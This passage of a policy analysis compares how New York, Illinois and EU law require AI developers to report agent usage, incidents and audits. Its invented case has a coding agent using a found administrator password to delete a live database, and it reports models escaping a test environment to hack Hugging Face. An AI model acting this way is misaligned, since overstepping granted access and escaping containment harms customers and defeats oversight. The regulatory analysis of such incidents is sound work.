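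Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a test database. The agent finds the database locked, discovers an administrator's password in a file, and uses it to delete the live database as well. The agent has gone beyond the request, and its use of the password might be evidence that the model would break into other systems. Before the amendment, the developer would therefore have had to consider reporting the incident, even if the customer restored everything from a backup. Under the amended Act, which uses California's definition of an incident, the developer would almost certainly not have to report it.

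The old clause would still have missed much of what usage data are meant to show. It covered agents that acted "other than at the request of a user". A user who turns off approvals and leaves an agent running overnight has requested autonomy, so the clause would not have covered the agent's independence. When an agent did depart from its instructions, the developer would have been the first to judge whether this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The clause would have produced reports of near misses, with no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

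The bill also defined "deploy" more broadly, to include a developer's own use of a model for anything other than training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A company would have had to publish a safety protocol before using an unreleased model in its accounting department, but the development exception might have covered engineers using the model to help build its successor. The bill did not require statistics on either kind of use.

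The wording disappeared when Governor Hochul replaced the bill. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky cited two people who had read the proposal and said Hochul wanted to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's, with minimal changes. Under the substitute, developers would report only after harm had occurred. The sources also said she was going further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had asked. At the time, a super PAC funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president was running ads attacking the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. The governor's spokesperson denied that campaign donations influenced government decisions.

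Legislators recovered the deadline and the new office, but not the original definition of "safety incident". The San Francisco Public Press traced the change to the replacement of that term with "critical safety incident", which used 12 lines of California's text. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, told the newspaper that he had failed to persuade the governor's office not to use California's model, and he spoke of trying again. He and his spokesman were talking about incident reporting and stolen weights. The clause on autonomous behaviour seems to have been dropped with the surrounding text, without a separate argument about agents.

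### What Illinois's auditor may see

An earlier draft of New York's bill, in the records of the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Legislators dropped this requirement before the June vote. Illinois's SB 315 includes a very similarly worded requirement, and Levi and colleagues note that it is the only one of the three state laws to require an audit.

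A large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

The Illinois General Assembly's text of the act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10. That section is titled "Frontier AI framework", but it also contains the rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the audit covers incidents only through what the company's framework promises about identifying and responding to them. Lawyers have described the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues write of compliance with the Act's obligations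 in general, while DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes an audit of the section on frontier AI frameworks.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Usage records are not specifically listed, so access depends on whether the auditor needs them to check a particular duty. The most important is the company's duty to comply with its own framework.

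If a company's framework commits it to screening every unattended agent session for signs of a cyberattack, the auditor can hardly confirm this without session counts and screening logs. A policy document and an interview might be enough if the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring". The company therefore has considerable control over what the auditor sees, and a reason to write vaguely. New York's law may discourage this vagueness, because a company that publishes one framework for all three states must describe its practices in enough detail for New York, and the Illinois auditor would then hold it to that detail.

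Two other parts of section 10 might bring in usage records. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight, so logs of internal agents are easier to justify than logs of customers' agents. The rule against false statements could bring in customers' logs. If a developer publicly claimed that people supervised nearly all of its agents, as evidence that catastrophic risk was low, the auditor could test that claim against the records.

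Companies may restrict how the auditor handles sensitive material, for example by requiring the auditor to read it on their premises or by limiting note-taking and copying. These restrictions make it more practical to show an outsider customers' private code or sales figures, but they make it harder for the auditor to analyse millions of sessions with its own software.

The auditor's report must cover whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations, the state of its internal controls, the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. A reader could therefore learn that the auditor examined usage logs without seeing any figures from them.

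State officials may not learn much more. The company sends them the redacted report, and if they ask for access, it may redact trade secrets. Under New York's abandoned audit requirement, officials could have obtained the report on request with only the redactions that federal law required. Illinois's act exempts any unredacted report that officials might hold from public-records requests, but it gives them no clear right to demand one.

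Illinois also copied New York's disclosure statement, including the phrase "all the information required", and requires companies to renew it every year. Since Illinois has no equivalent of section 1429, that phrase is the act's only wording that might let officials ask for usage figures directly. The objections to reading the phrase broadly in New York apply in Illinois too. The Illinois agency sets the form on its website, which would be a strange way to create a major new reporting duty.

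Illinois's law differs in some smaller ways that favour disclosure. It requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would make companies easier to compare if any chose to include usage figures. It encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models too small to count as frontier models. It also has whistleblower protections similar to California's, whereas New York's amended Act has none of its own.

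### The invented case in New York and Illinois

The company with the coding agent would file a New York disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, owners and contacts. The statement would not include the two million sessions or the 12% without step-by-step approval. The company would not have to report the deleted database either, because New York's incident definition matches California's.

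A rule under section 1429 could require quarterly counts of agent sessions and the share run without step-by-step approval. The office could then include industry totals in its yearly report if they did not expose trade secrets. It still would not learn of the deletion unless the rule also covered failures.

Under the June 2025 bill, whether the company had to report the deletion would have depended on what the customer had asked for. A mistaken command that the customer had approved would not have been reportable. If the agent had bypassed a block set by the customer, the company would have had to decide whether this was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm and, if so, report it to the state within 72 hours.

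In Illinois, suppose the same quarter falls in 2028 and the company has promised in its framework to screen every unattended session for cyberattacks. The auditor compares the 240,000 unattended sessions with the screening logs and finds that the software skipped 30,000 of them. That is probably a material deviation, so the report must describe and explain it. The auditor now knows the number of unattended sessions and, if it asked for the total number of sessions, that 12% were unattended. The company could try to redact both figures as trade secrets and publish a version that mentions only a gap in screening. The audit might never cover the deleted database, because an accidental deletion is not a cyberattack and the company never promised to look for one.

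## What must general-purpose model providers report about use under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe how they expect people to use a model, but not to send regular figures on how people actually use it. It still comes closer to covering usage data than the state laws do. The European Commission can demand information from a provider and fine it for refusing. A voluntary code that most leading developers have signed also commits them to telling the Commission how each model "has been used". The Commission must keep nearly all of this information confidential.

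### The documentation that providers keep

Article 53 applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including many that are too small for the state laws to cover. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, lists four duties for these providers. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Only the training summary must be published, and it covers what went into the model.

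Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider shows it to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XII lists what companies building on the model must receive. These are the items that bear on use:

| Item | Annex XI (authorities) | Annex XII (companies building on the model) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
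| Tasks the model is intended to perform, and the kinds of AI system it can go into | Yes | Yes | Expected use |
| Acceptable use policies | Yes | Yes | Rules on use |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Technical means of building the model into a system, such as tools and instructions | Yes | Yes | Possible use |
| How the model interacts, or can interact, with outside hardware or software | No | Yes | Possible use |
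| How software components fit together | Only for models with systemic risk | No | Design |

A provider could complete every row on the day of release, before any customer had used the model. Methods of distribution are deployment data, because they show whether customers reach the model through the provider's own coding agent, through other companies' software or by downloading the weights. The row on outside hardware and software comes closest to covering agents. For that row, a provider would tell companies building on its model that the model can run commands on a computer, but not how many customers have connected it to a live database.

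Annex XI also requires providers to document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. This is more naturally read as training energy, because the item appears in a list about how the provider developed the model, and a provider that does not know the figure may base it on the computing resources used. If the figure also included the energy spent on answering customers, it would roughly track total use.

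Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce either kind of documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and "information on model usage". That phrase probably means instructions for running the model, since these developers have no usage logs to publish. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Providers must keep the technical documentation up to date, but they have to submit it only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

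Article 53 entitles a company that builds an agent on someone else's model to the Annex XII documentation, but it does not require the company to tell the model's provider what customers do with the agent. The provider can count the requests that reach its servers, but it often cannot tell whether a person approved the resulting actions, because that happens in the other company's software.

The Commission could add usage items to these lists without a new law. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months (six if either extends the period). The amendment must respond to "evolving technological developments", and the spread of agents that work unattended for hours would be a reasonable example. The EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for legislators, so a provider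 could argue that the Commission has no power to turn a description of a model into a record of customers' behaviour. Even if that argument failed, providers would still hand over the documentation only on request.

### User numbers as a ground for classification

Annex XIII does mention user numbers, as one way to decide which models deserve stricter rules. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The Commission can also classify a smaller model by its own decision. For this it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

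- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the computing power used for training
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and scalability and the tools it has access to
- the model's impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU
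- the number of registered end users

These criteria reveal little about how people use a model. A provider with 10,000 business customers has the same reach on this measure whether each customer opens an agent once a month or runs it all night. Autonomy and tool access are listed under benchmarks and evaluations, so they describe what the model can do in testing, not how much freedom customers give it.

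Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission only when a model reaches the capability threshold or the provider learns that it will, and the provider then has two weeks to do so. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model has met the threshold, and a figure for training computation would usually be enough. The Act does not require a provider to report its user numbers to the Commission when they pass 10,000, or require the Commission to include user numbers in its published list of models with systemic risk.

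The user criteria hardly matter for the companies that the state laws cover. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is over ten times the EU's threshold, so the Commission can classify it without considering how many users it has. The criteria matter for smaller models that become very popular. The provider of a model classified on these criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons, and it might choose to submit figures showing that it had lost customers.

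### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 is the main way a regulator could obtain usage figures. It lets the Commission request the documentation that providers keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess their compliance with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

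The Commission would have a good case for requesting figures on unattended agents. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's use, as well as its development and release. If a provider concluded that the risk of unsupervised cyberattacks was low because customers approve most of what its agents do, the Commission could hardly judge that conclusion without asking how often customers approve the agents' actions.

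Article 78 limits this power. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete them once they no longer need them. That makes it hard to build a quarterly series, because each request needs its own purpose and tracking economic trends would not qualify. The Act also leaves open whether a provider must calculate a figure it does not already have. A company that had never classified its sessions by level of approval could truthfully answer that it did not know.

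Article 78 also obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so figures on sessions would very probably stay secret.

A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request for information if it shows that it needs the information for its own tasks. The panel may send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Under Article 92, the AI Office can then test the model itself, through the provider's interface or by examining source code. Testing would reveal the model's capabilities but not how customers use it.

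The AI Office also has powers over agents as products. Since the July 2026 amendments, it alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would usually include a developer's own coding agent. Under Article 75a it can inspect the company's premises and order the company to provide access to the system, explain it, and keep any data needed to check compliance. An order to preserve session logs would be very useful after an accident. But these powers serve to enforce the Act's duties on AI systems, and few of those duties apply to an agent that is not high-risk.

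### Serious incidents under Article 55

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against cyberattack. They must also track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The Act's definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's definition of a critical safety incident. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

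- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no billion-dollar threshold for property damage, which counts even if no one is hurt. But it does not define "serious" or "property". An agent wrecking a factory's machines would clearly qualify. Deleted files or $40 million in fraudulent invoices might not, because a provider could argue that data and money are not property in this sense. The Act also covers harm caused "directly or indirectly", which makes it harder for a provider to avoid the duty by blaming a customer's careless settings.

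The duty also applies to incidents in which an agent did what its user asked. New York's abandoned bill of June 2025 would have covered only behaviour that the user had not requested, whereas a mistaken command can lead to a serious incident under the EU definition. As in the United States, the reports would count failures but not the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

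Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply with them. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months with comments from companies and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A provider may sign the Code and rely on it to show compliance until official technical standards exist. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission also considers a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

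The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign.

The Code has three chapters. The one on copyright has no bearing on use. The Transparency chapter, in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per luso dellIA per finalita generali* (2025), covers the documentation in Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains the signatories' commitments about actual use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces its text in *Safety & Security Chapter* on a website about the Act. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would bind only about 5 to 15 companies.

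#### Monitoring after release

Signatories commit to monitoring each model from release until withdrawal to find out whether its systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether their reports to the AI Office need updating. A signatory that sells products built on its own model must also monitor the model inside those products. A company with its own coding agent, for example, has to monitor what the model does there and cannot rely on tests of the model alone.

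The chapter lists 11 example methods, which signatories must "take into account" but need not all use. Several would produce usage data:

- logging and analysing a model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy
- collecting information about customers who break the rules on use
- searching code repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use
- collecting feedback from users

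Even the developer of a downloadable model can do some monitoring by searching public sources, which does not require access to anyone's logs. These searches will turn up anecdotes and traces, but not rates. A signatory that logs sessions has no duty to calculate any particular statistic from them, such as the share that ran without approval.

The chapter covers three features of agents more directly. For the purpose of identifying risks, signatories treat each of these as a possible source of systemic risk:

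- a model's access to tools
- the level of human oversight
- the number of business users and end users, including the users of products built on the model

A signatory should therefore consider how many people use its agents and how closely those people supervise them. But a commitment to consider these things is weaker than a commitment to measure them, so a company could discuss human oversight carefully without giving any numbers.

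#### What goes to the AI Office

A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model. The report must describe "how the model has been used" and how the company expects people to use it, including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The chapter's glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", so customers' use counts. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent clause.

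The clause matters most when a signatory updates the report. At release, customers have not used the model yet, so the part about past use can cover little besides testing and the company's own internal use. An update six months later would have to describe what customers had been doing with the model. The chapter requires only a description, though, and does not specify any figures, categories or period. One company might send a page of statistics by task and level of approval, while another might write only that customers mainly used the model for coding and research.

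Signatories must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into systems. The AI Office can check later figures against these explanations. If a company assumed that most customers would approve each action, the AI Office could hardly ignore a report that most did not.

The rules on updating go well beyond California's, which never require a new transparency report for a model that stays on sale unmodified. A signatory must update its Model Report, even if the model is unchanged, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially weakened. The chapter's examples include new tools, more computing power for each task, serious incidents, near misses, and a material change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it.

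Whether a change in use weakens a company's safety argument depends on what the argument was. If the company argued that its model was safe because it was bad at hacking, customers could leave the model unattended ten times as often without weakening that argument, but the same change would undermine an argument that relied on human supervision.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as no riskier than one already assessed. Affordances are, roughly, the opportunities that a model's settings and surroundings give it to act. The chapter lists the level of human oversight and the number of users under the heading "Model affordances and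 other systemic risk sources", without saying which are affordances. A regulator could argue that a jump in unattended sessions changes the model's affordances, so the report is due. A company could answer that the jump is only a change in use, which the exemption does not mention.

The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except those that national security laws require. That is a large advantage over California, where companies can remove trade secrets from transparency reports before anyone outside the company sees them. The AI Office can also request a detailed description of how a model fits into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows. The signatory must keep that documentation for at least ten years after the model's release.

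A signatory must reassess its safety framework once a year, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate, considering how people use its models now and how it expects them to do so over the next 12 months. The AI Office receives the framework and any updates, but the chapter does not require signatories to send it the assessment.

#### Incident reports under the Code

The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting the serious incidents in Article 55, and adds cybersecurity breaches to those incidents. The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

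| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Under SB 53, developers need not look for incidents beyond what they commit to in their own frameworks. Signatories of the Code commit to reviewing police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to telling users and companies that build on the model how to report problems.

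The first report covers basic facts such as the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send follow-up reports every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it. The final report must include the causes and any connected patterns the company found through monitoring, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses", meaning situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. This is the clearest requirement in the chapter for aggregate data on events after release, but it applies only after a serious incident.

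#### What the public sees

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove details that are commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It need not include the description of how people have used the model, so a company could omit that description and still keep its commitments.

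### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Incidents involving agents had already shown what the Commission might want to know. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both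 accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post, or if the notification did not reach Parliament.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. Euractiv reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. It is unclear whether any question concerned how customers use agents, though questions about safety easily could.

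The AI Office titled these documents "Simple request for information", which may affect how much companies reveal. Article 75a, which governs AI systems rather than models, lets a company decline to answer a simple request, as long as any answer it gives is accurate. Article 91, which covers models, has no such category, and the Act provides for fines when a provider fails to comply with an Article 91 request, so a model provider would be unwise to assume that the title made answering optional.

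The Commission has since taken a harder tone, through warnings and questions rather than penalties. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

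The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. These companies could be a useful source of information about agents, because they often have approval records that the model's provider lacks.

Staffing may limit how much usage data the AI Office could handle, even if it asked for more. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit.

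The AI Office does not appear to have issued guidance devoted to agents. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on topics such as prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system, but not on agents. The Safety and Security chapter names AI agents only in its examples of safety measures, alongside ways to identify models and tools for monitoring incidents. Providers must therefore work out how "use" and "human oversight" apply to an agent that works overnight on a plan its user approved at the start. The chapter's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, so a review in 2027 would be a natural time to clarify these terms and specify figures.

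### The invented case in the EU

Suppose the company with the coding agent also sells it in Europe and has signed the Code. Its model is classified as having systemic risk because of the computing power used to train it, regardless of how many customers it has. The documentation under Annex XI would list coding as an intended task but would not include the two million sessions, the 12% that ran without step-by-step approval, or the deletion.

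The Code would require the company to monitor the model inside its agent, so the company would probably know that 12% of sessions ran without step-by-step approval. Whether the AI Office learned the figure would depend on the company's earlier safety argument. If the company had told the AI Office that only about 3% of sessions would run this way, and had relied on that estimate to judge the risk of cyberattacks acceptable, a share four times as high would be a strong reason to update the Model Report. If it had relied only on tests of the model's hacking ability, it could wait for the next six-monthly report, if one was due, and write only that customers often let the agent work alone.

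The Commission would not have to wait and could use Article 91 to request the number of sessions, the share that ran without step-by-step approval and any deletions the company had recorded, provided it explained why it needed this information to check compliance with Article 55. It could do this even if the company had refused to sign the Code. The Commission would have to delete the figures once it no longer needed them.

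The deleted database is a harder case. A $3 million loss may well be serious, but the company could argue that a database is not property. If the database held personal data, its loss might also breach data-protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. A cautious company would report the deletion within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. Its final report would have to include related near misses, such as 40 other sessions in which a permission setting blocked the agent's attempt to delete a live database. If the AI Office had also asked for the number of sessions, it could compare those 41 events with the two million sessions.

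## Do the EU's post-market monitoring duties cover AI agents?

The EU's post-market monitoring duties cover an AI agent only if it is a high-risk system under the AI Act, which depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it. For example, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but a general coding agent normally isn't, however much freedom its users give it.

Where the duties apply, they go further than anything in the state laws, because providers must collect data on how a product performs for as long as customers use it. Companies volunteer to monitor their models under the Code of Practice, but this duty is compulsory and covers the finished product. The data stay with the companies unless a regulator asks for them or a serious incident occurs. The duties will not bind any agent before December 2027.

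### What Article 72 requires

The AI Act defines post-market monitoring as everything a provider does to collect and review "experience gained from the use" of its systems, so that it can spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, obliges providers of high-risk systems to do this in several steps:

1. The provider writes a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation it must prepare before selling the system.
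2. It actively and systematically collects data on the system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. Deployers may supply the data, or the provider may find them elsewhere.
3. It analyses the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Where relevant, it also analyses how the system interacts with other AI systems.
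4. It uses the results to reassess the system's risks. If the system no longer complies, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so performance data are not quite the same as usage data. The two overlap because a provider must know how many times customers used the system to calculate an error rate. A provider that monitors properly will therefore have a session count, which the state laws don't require.

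It is less clear whether the provider must also measure how often and how quickly people approve the system's recommendations. No clause lists such data, but the better reading is that a provider should collect it where human oversight is an important safeguard. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, override their output and stop them. A provider could argue that a stop button and clear instructions meet this requirement. But if its data showed that reviewers accepted 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations, most of them within two seconds, the provider would struggle to maintain that people were effectively overseeing the system. Monitoring under Article 72 is meant to test such claims against experience.

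The monitoring must be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, which gives a provider some room to collect less. Banks and makers of regulated products can add the required elements to monitoring systems they already run.

### Where the data come from

Logs are the main source of monitoring data. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must support post-market monitoring and help people identify risks, but the Act does not list what the log must contain for most systems. A company selling a hiring agent would have to decide whether to record each approval by a recruiter.

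The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those systems must log when each use started and ended and who verified the results. A similar record for agents would show how long they ran and whether a person checked the work, which are two of the most useful facts about their use.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The provider will usually hold most of the log if an agent runs on its servers, but an employer that runs the agent on its own machines may hold all of it.

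Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, "where relevant", to inform the provider. The Act sets no format or timetable for this feedback, so a provider whose agent runs on customers' machines may need to write a reporting duty into its contracts. A deployer that has reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and alert both the provider and the authorities.

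Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines the same way for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The provider must report an incident within 15 days to the authorities of the country where it happened. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

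These deadlines start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. With agents, a customer will often discover the damage before the company that sold the agent does. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first and then the authorities.

For the systems listed in Annex III, Article 73 requires providers already subject to equivalent reporting rules under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

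### Who sees the data

None of these provisions makes a company publish statistics on use.

| Information | Who holds it | How it leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Provider, for ten years after release | Authorities can ask for it |
| Performance data and analysis | Provider | Authorities can ask for what they need to check compliance |
| Logs | Provider or deployer, depending on who controls them | Authorities can get the provider's logs by giving reasons |
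| Serious-incident reports | Provider and authorities | Provider must send them, and national authorities must notify the Commission |
| Registration entry | EU database, mostly public | Provider enters it, and public bodies enter their own use |

Authorities must keep what they receive confidential. The main exception is the registration database, which contains some deployment data. Public bodies must register when they use a system listed in Annex III, so a jobseeker could find out that a city's employment office uses a screening agent. The database would not show how many applicants the agent had rejected or how often staff overruled it, and entries on policing, migration and border control are not public. A private employer doesn't have to register its use, but it must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

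The EU requires regular reports on the use of AI in one field, biometric identification. National authorities must report each year to the Commission on police use of real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places. The reporting template must include the number of authorisation decisions and their results, and the Commission must publish yearly reports based on the aggregated data. Users of systems that identify people from recorded material must also send authorities annual reports, which may combine several deployments.

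Legislators therefore knew how to write a duty to report use but did not include one in Article 72. A plausible reason is that police forces are public bodies with coercive powers, whereas a company's session counts may be trade secrets. Trade secrecy justifies protecting individual companies' figures, but it is a weaker reason for withholding industry totals.

### When an agent is high-risk

Under Article 6, the route to high-risk status through regulated products is open only where the product needs an independent safety assessment, as some medical devices do. For agents, the more important route is Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas:

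- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as welfare benefits and credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

Whether a system falls under one of these uses depends on the provider's intended purpose, including what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

Annex III lists systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so it covers an agent that reads applications, searches the web for each candidate's work, ranks the candidates and emails rejections to the bottom half.

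The provider of an agent that ranks job candidates might try to use an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But a system on the Act's high-risk list is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling broadly enough to cover most ranking of candidates by their likely performance at work, so the provider would have to comply with the monitoring duties in Article 72.

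The provider could not avoid this by requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. It can matter only as evidence for an exemption, such as by showing that the system's task is preparatory.

The provider also could not avoid these duties by dividing the work among several agents, with one collecting applications, another extracting facts and a third ranking candidates. The Commission would treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system. A separate agent that only booked interview rooms would probably not be covered, because it would not influence any decision about a candidate.

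Writing and running software is not a use listed in Annex III, so the general coding agent in the invented case is outside Article 72 if the company sells it only for that purpose. This holds whether a person approves every command or the agent runs all night with access to a live database.

The same agent could become high-risk if it were sold for a different purpose. A version that an employer bought to score its programmers' performance would fall under the employment heading, which covers monitoring and evaluating workers. A version sold as a safety component for operating a water supply would fall under critical infrastructure. Since the July 2026 amendment, systems used only for convenience, automation or better performance do not count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

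### A general agent put to a high-risk use

Many agents are sold for nearly any task on a computer, and their providers may never mention high-risk uses such as hiring. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertisements showed the agent sorting job applications.

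If a court agreed, a general agent could be high-risk as a whole. Article 72 applies to high-risk systems, not to high-risk uses of them, so the provider might have to monitor the agent's performance in coding sessions as well as hiring sessions. This is the widest reading of the EU's monitoring duties, and a provider could avoid the broader duty by clearly excluding the listed uses in all its materials.

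Once the provider has excluded those uses, responsibility can pass to the customer. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. A recruitment firm that set up a general-purpose agent to rank candidates would need its own monitoring plan and would have to report serious incidents itself. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

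A firm that turns an AI agent into a high-risk system, and so becomes its new provider, may lack the data it needs for monitoring, because the original provider often runs the agent and keeps the logs. The original provider must normally cooperate by sharing documents and known limitations and failures with the new provider, and by giving it technical access for testing. The July 2026 amendment listed these items and made violations subject to fines. The list doesn't include a continuing supply of logs, although the Act also requires "other assistance" that the new provider can reasonably expect. The original provider owes none of this cooperation if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

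An original provider that clearly excludes high-risk uses can therefore avoid having to monitor them or help the customer do so. This is fair when the customer has ignored the provider's rules. But it also leaves the customer to monitor with only its own small share of the records, while the original provider, which has the most complete records, may have no duty to examine them.

### Do the Act's categories fit agents?

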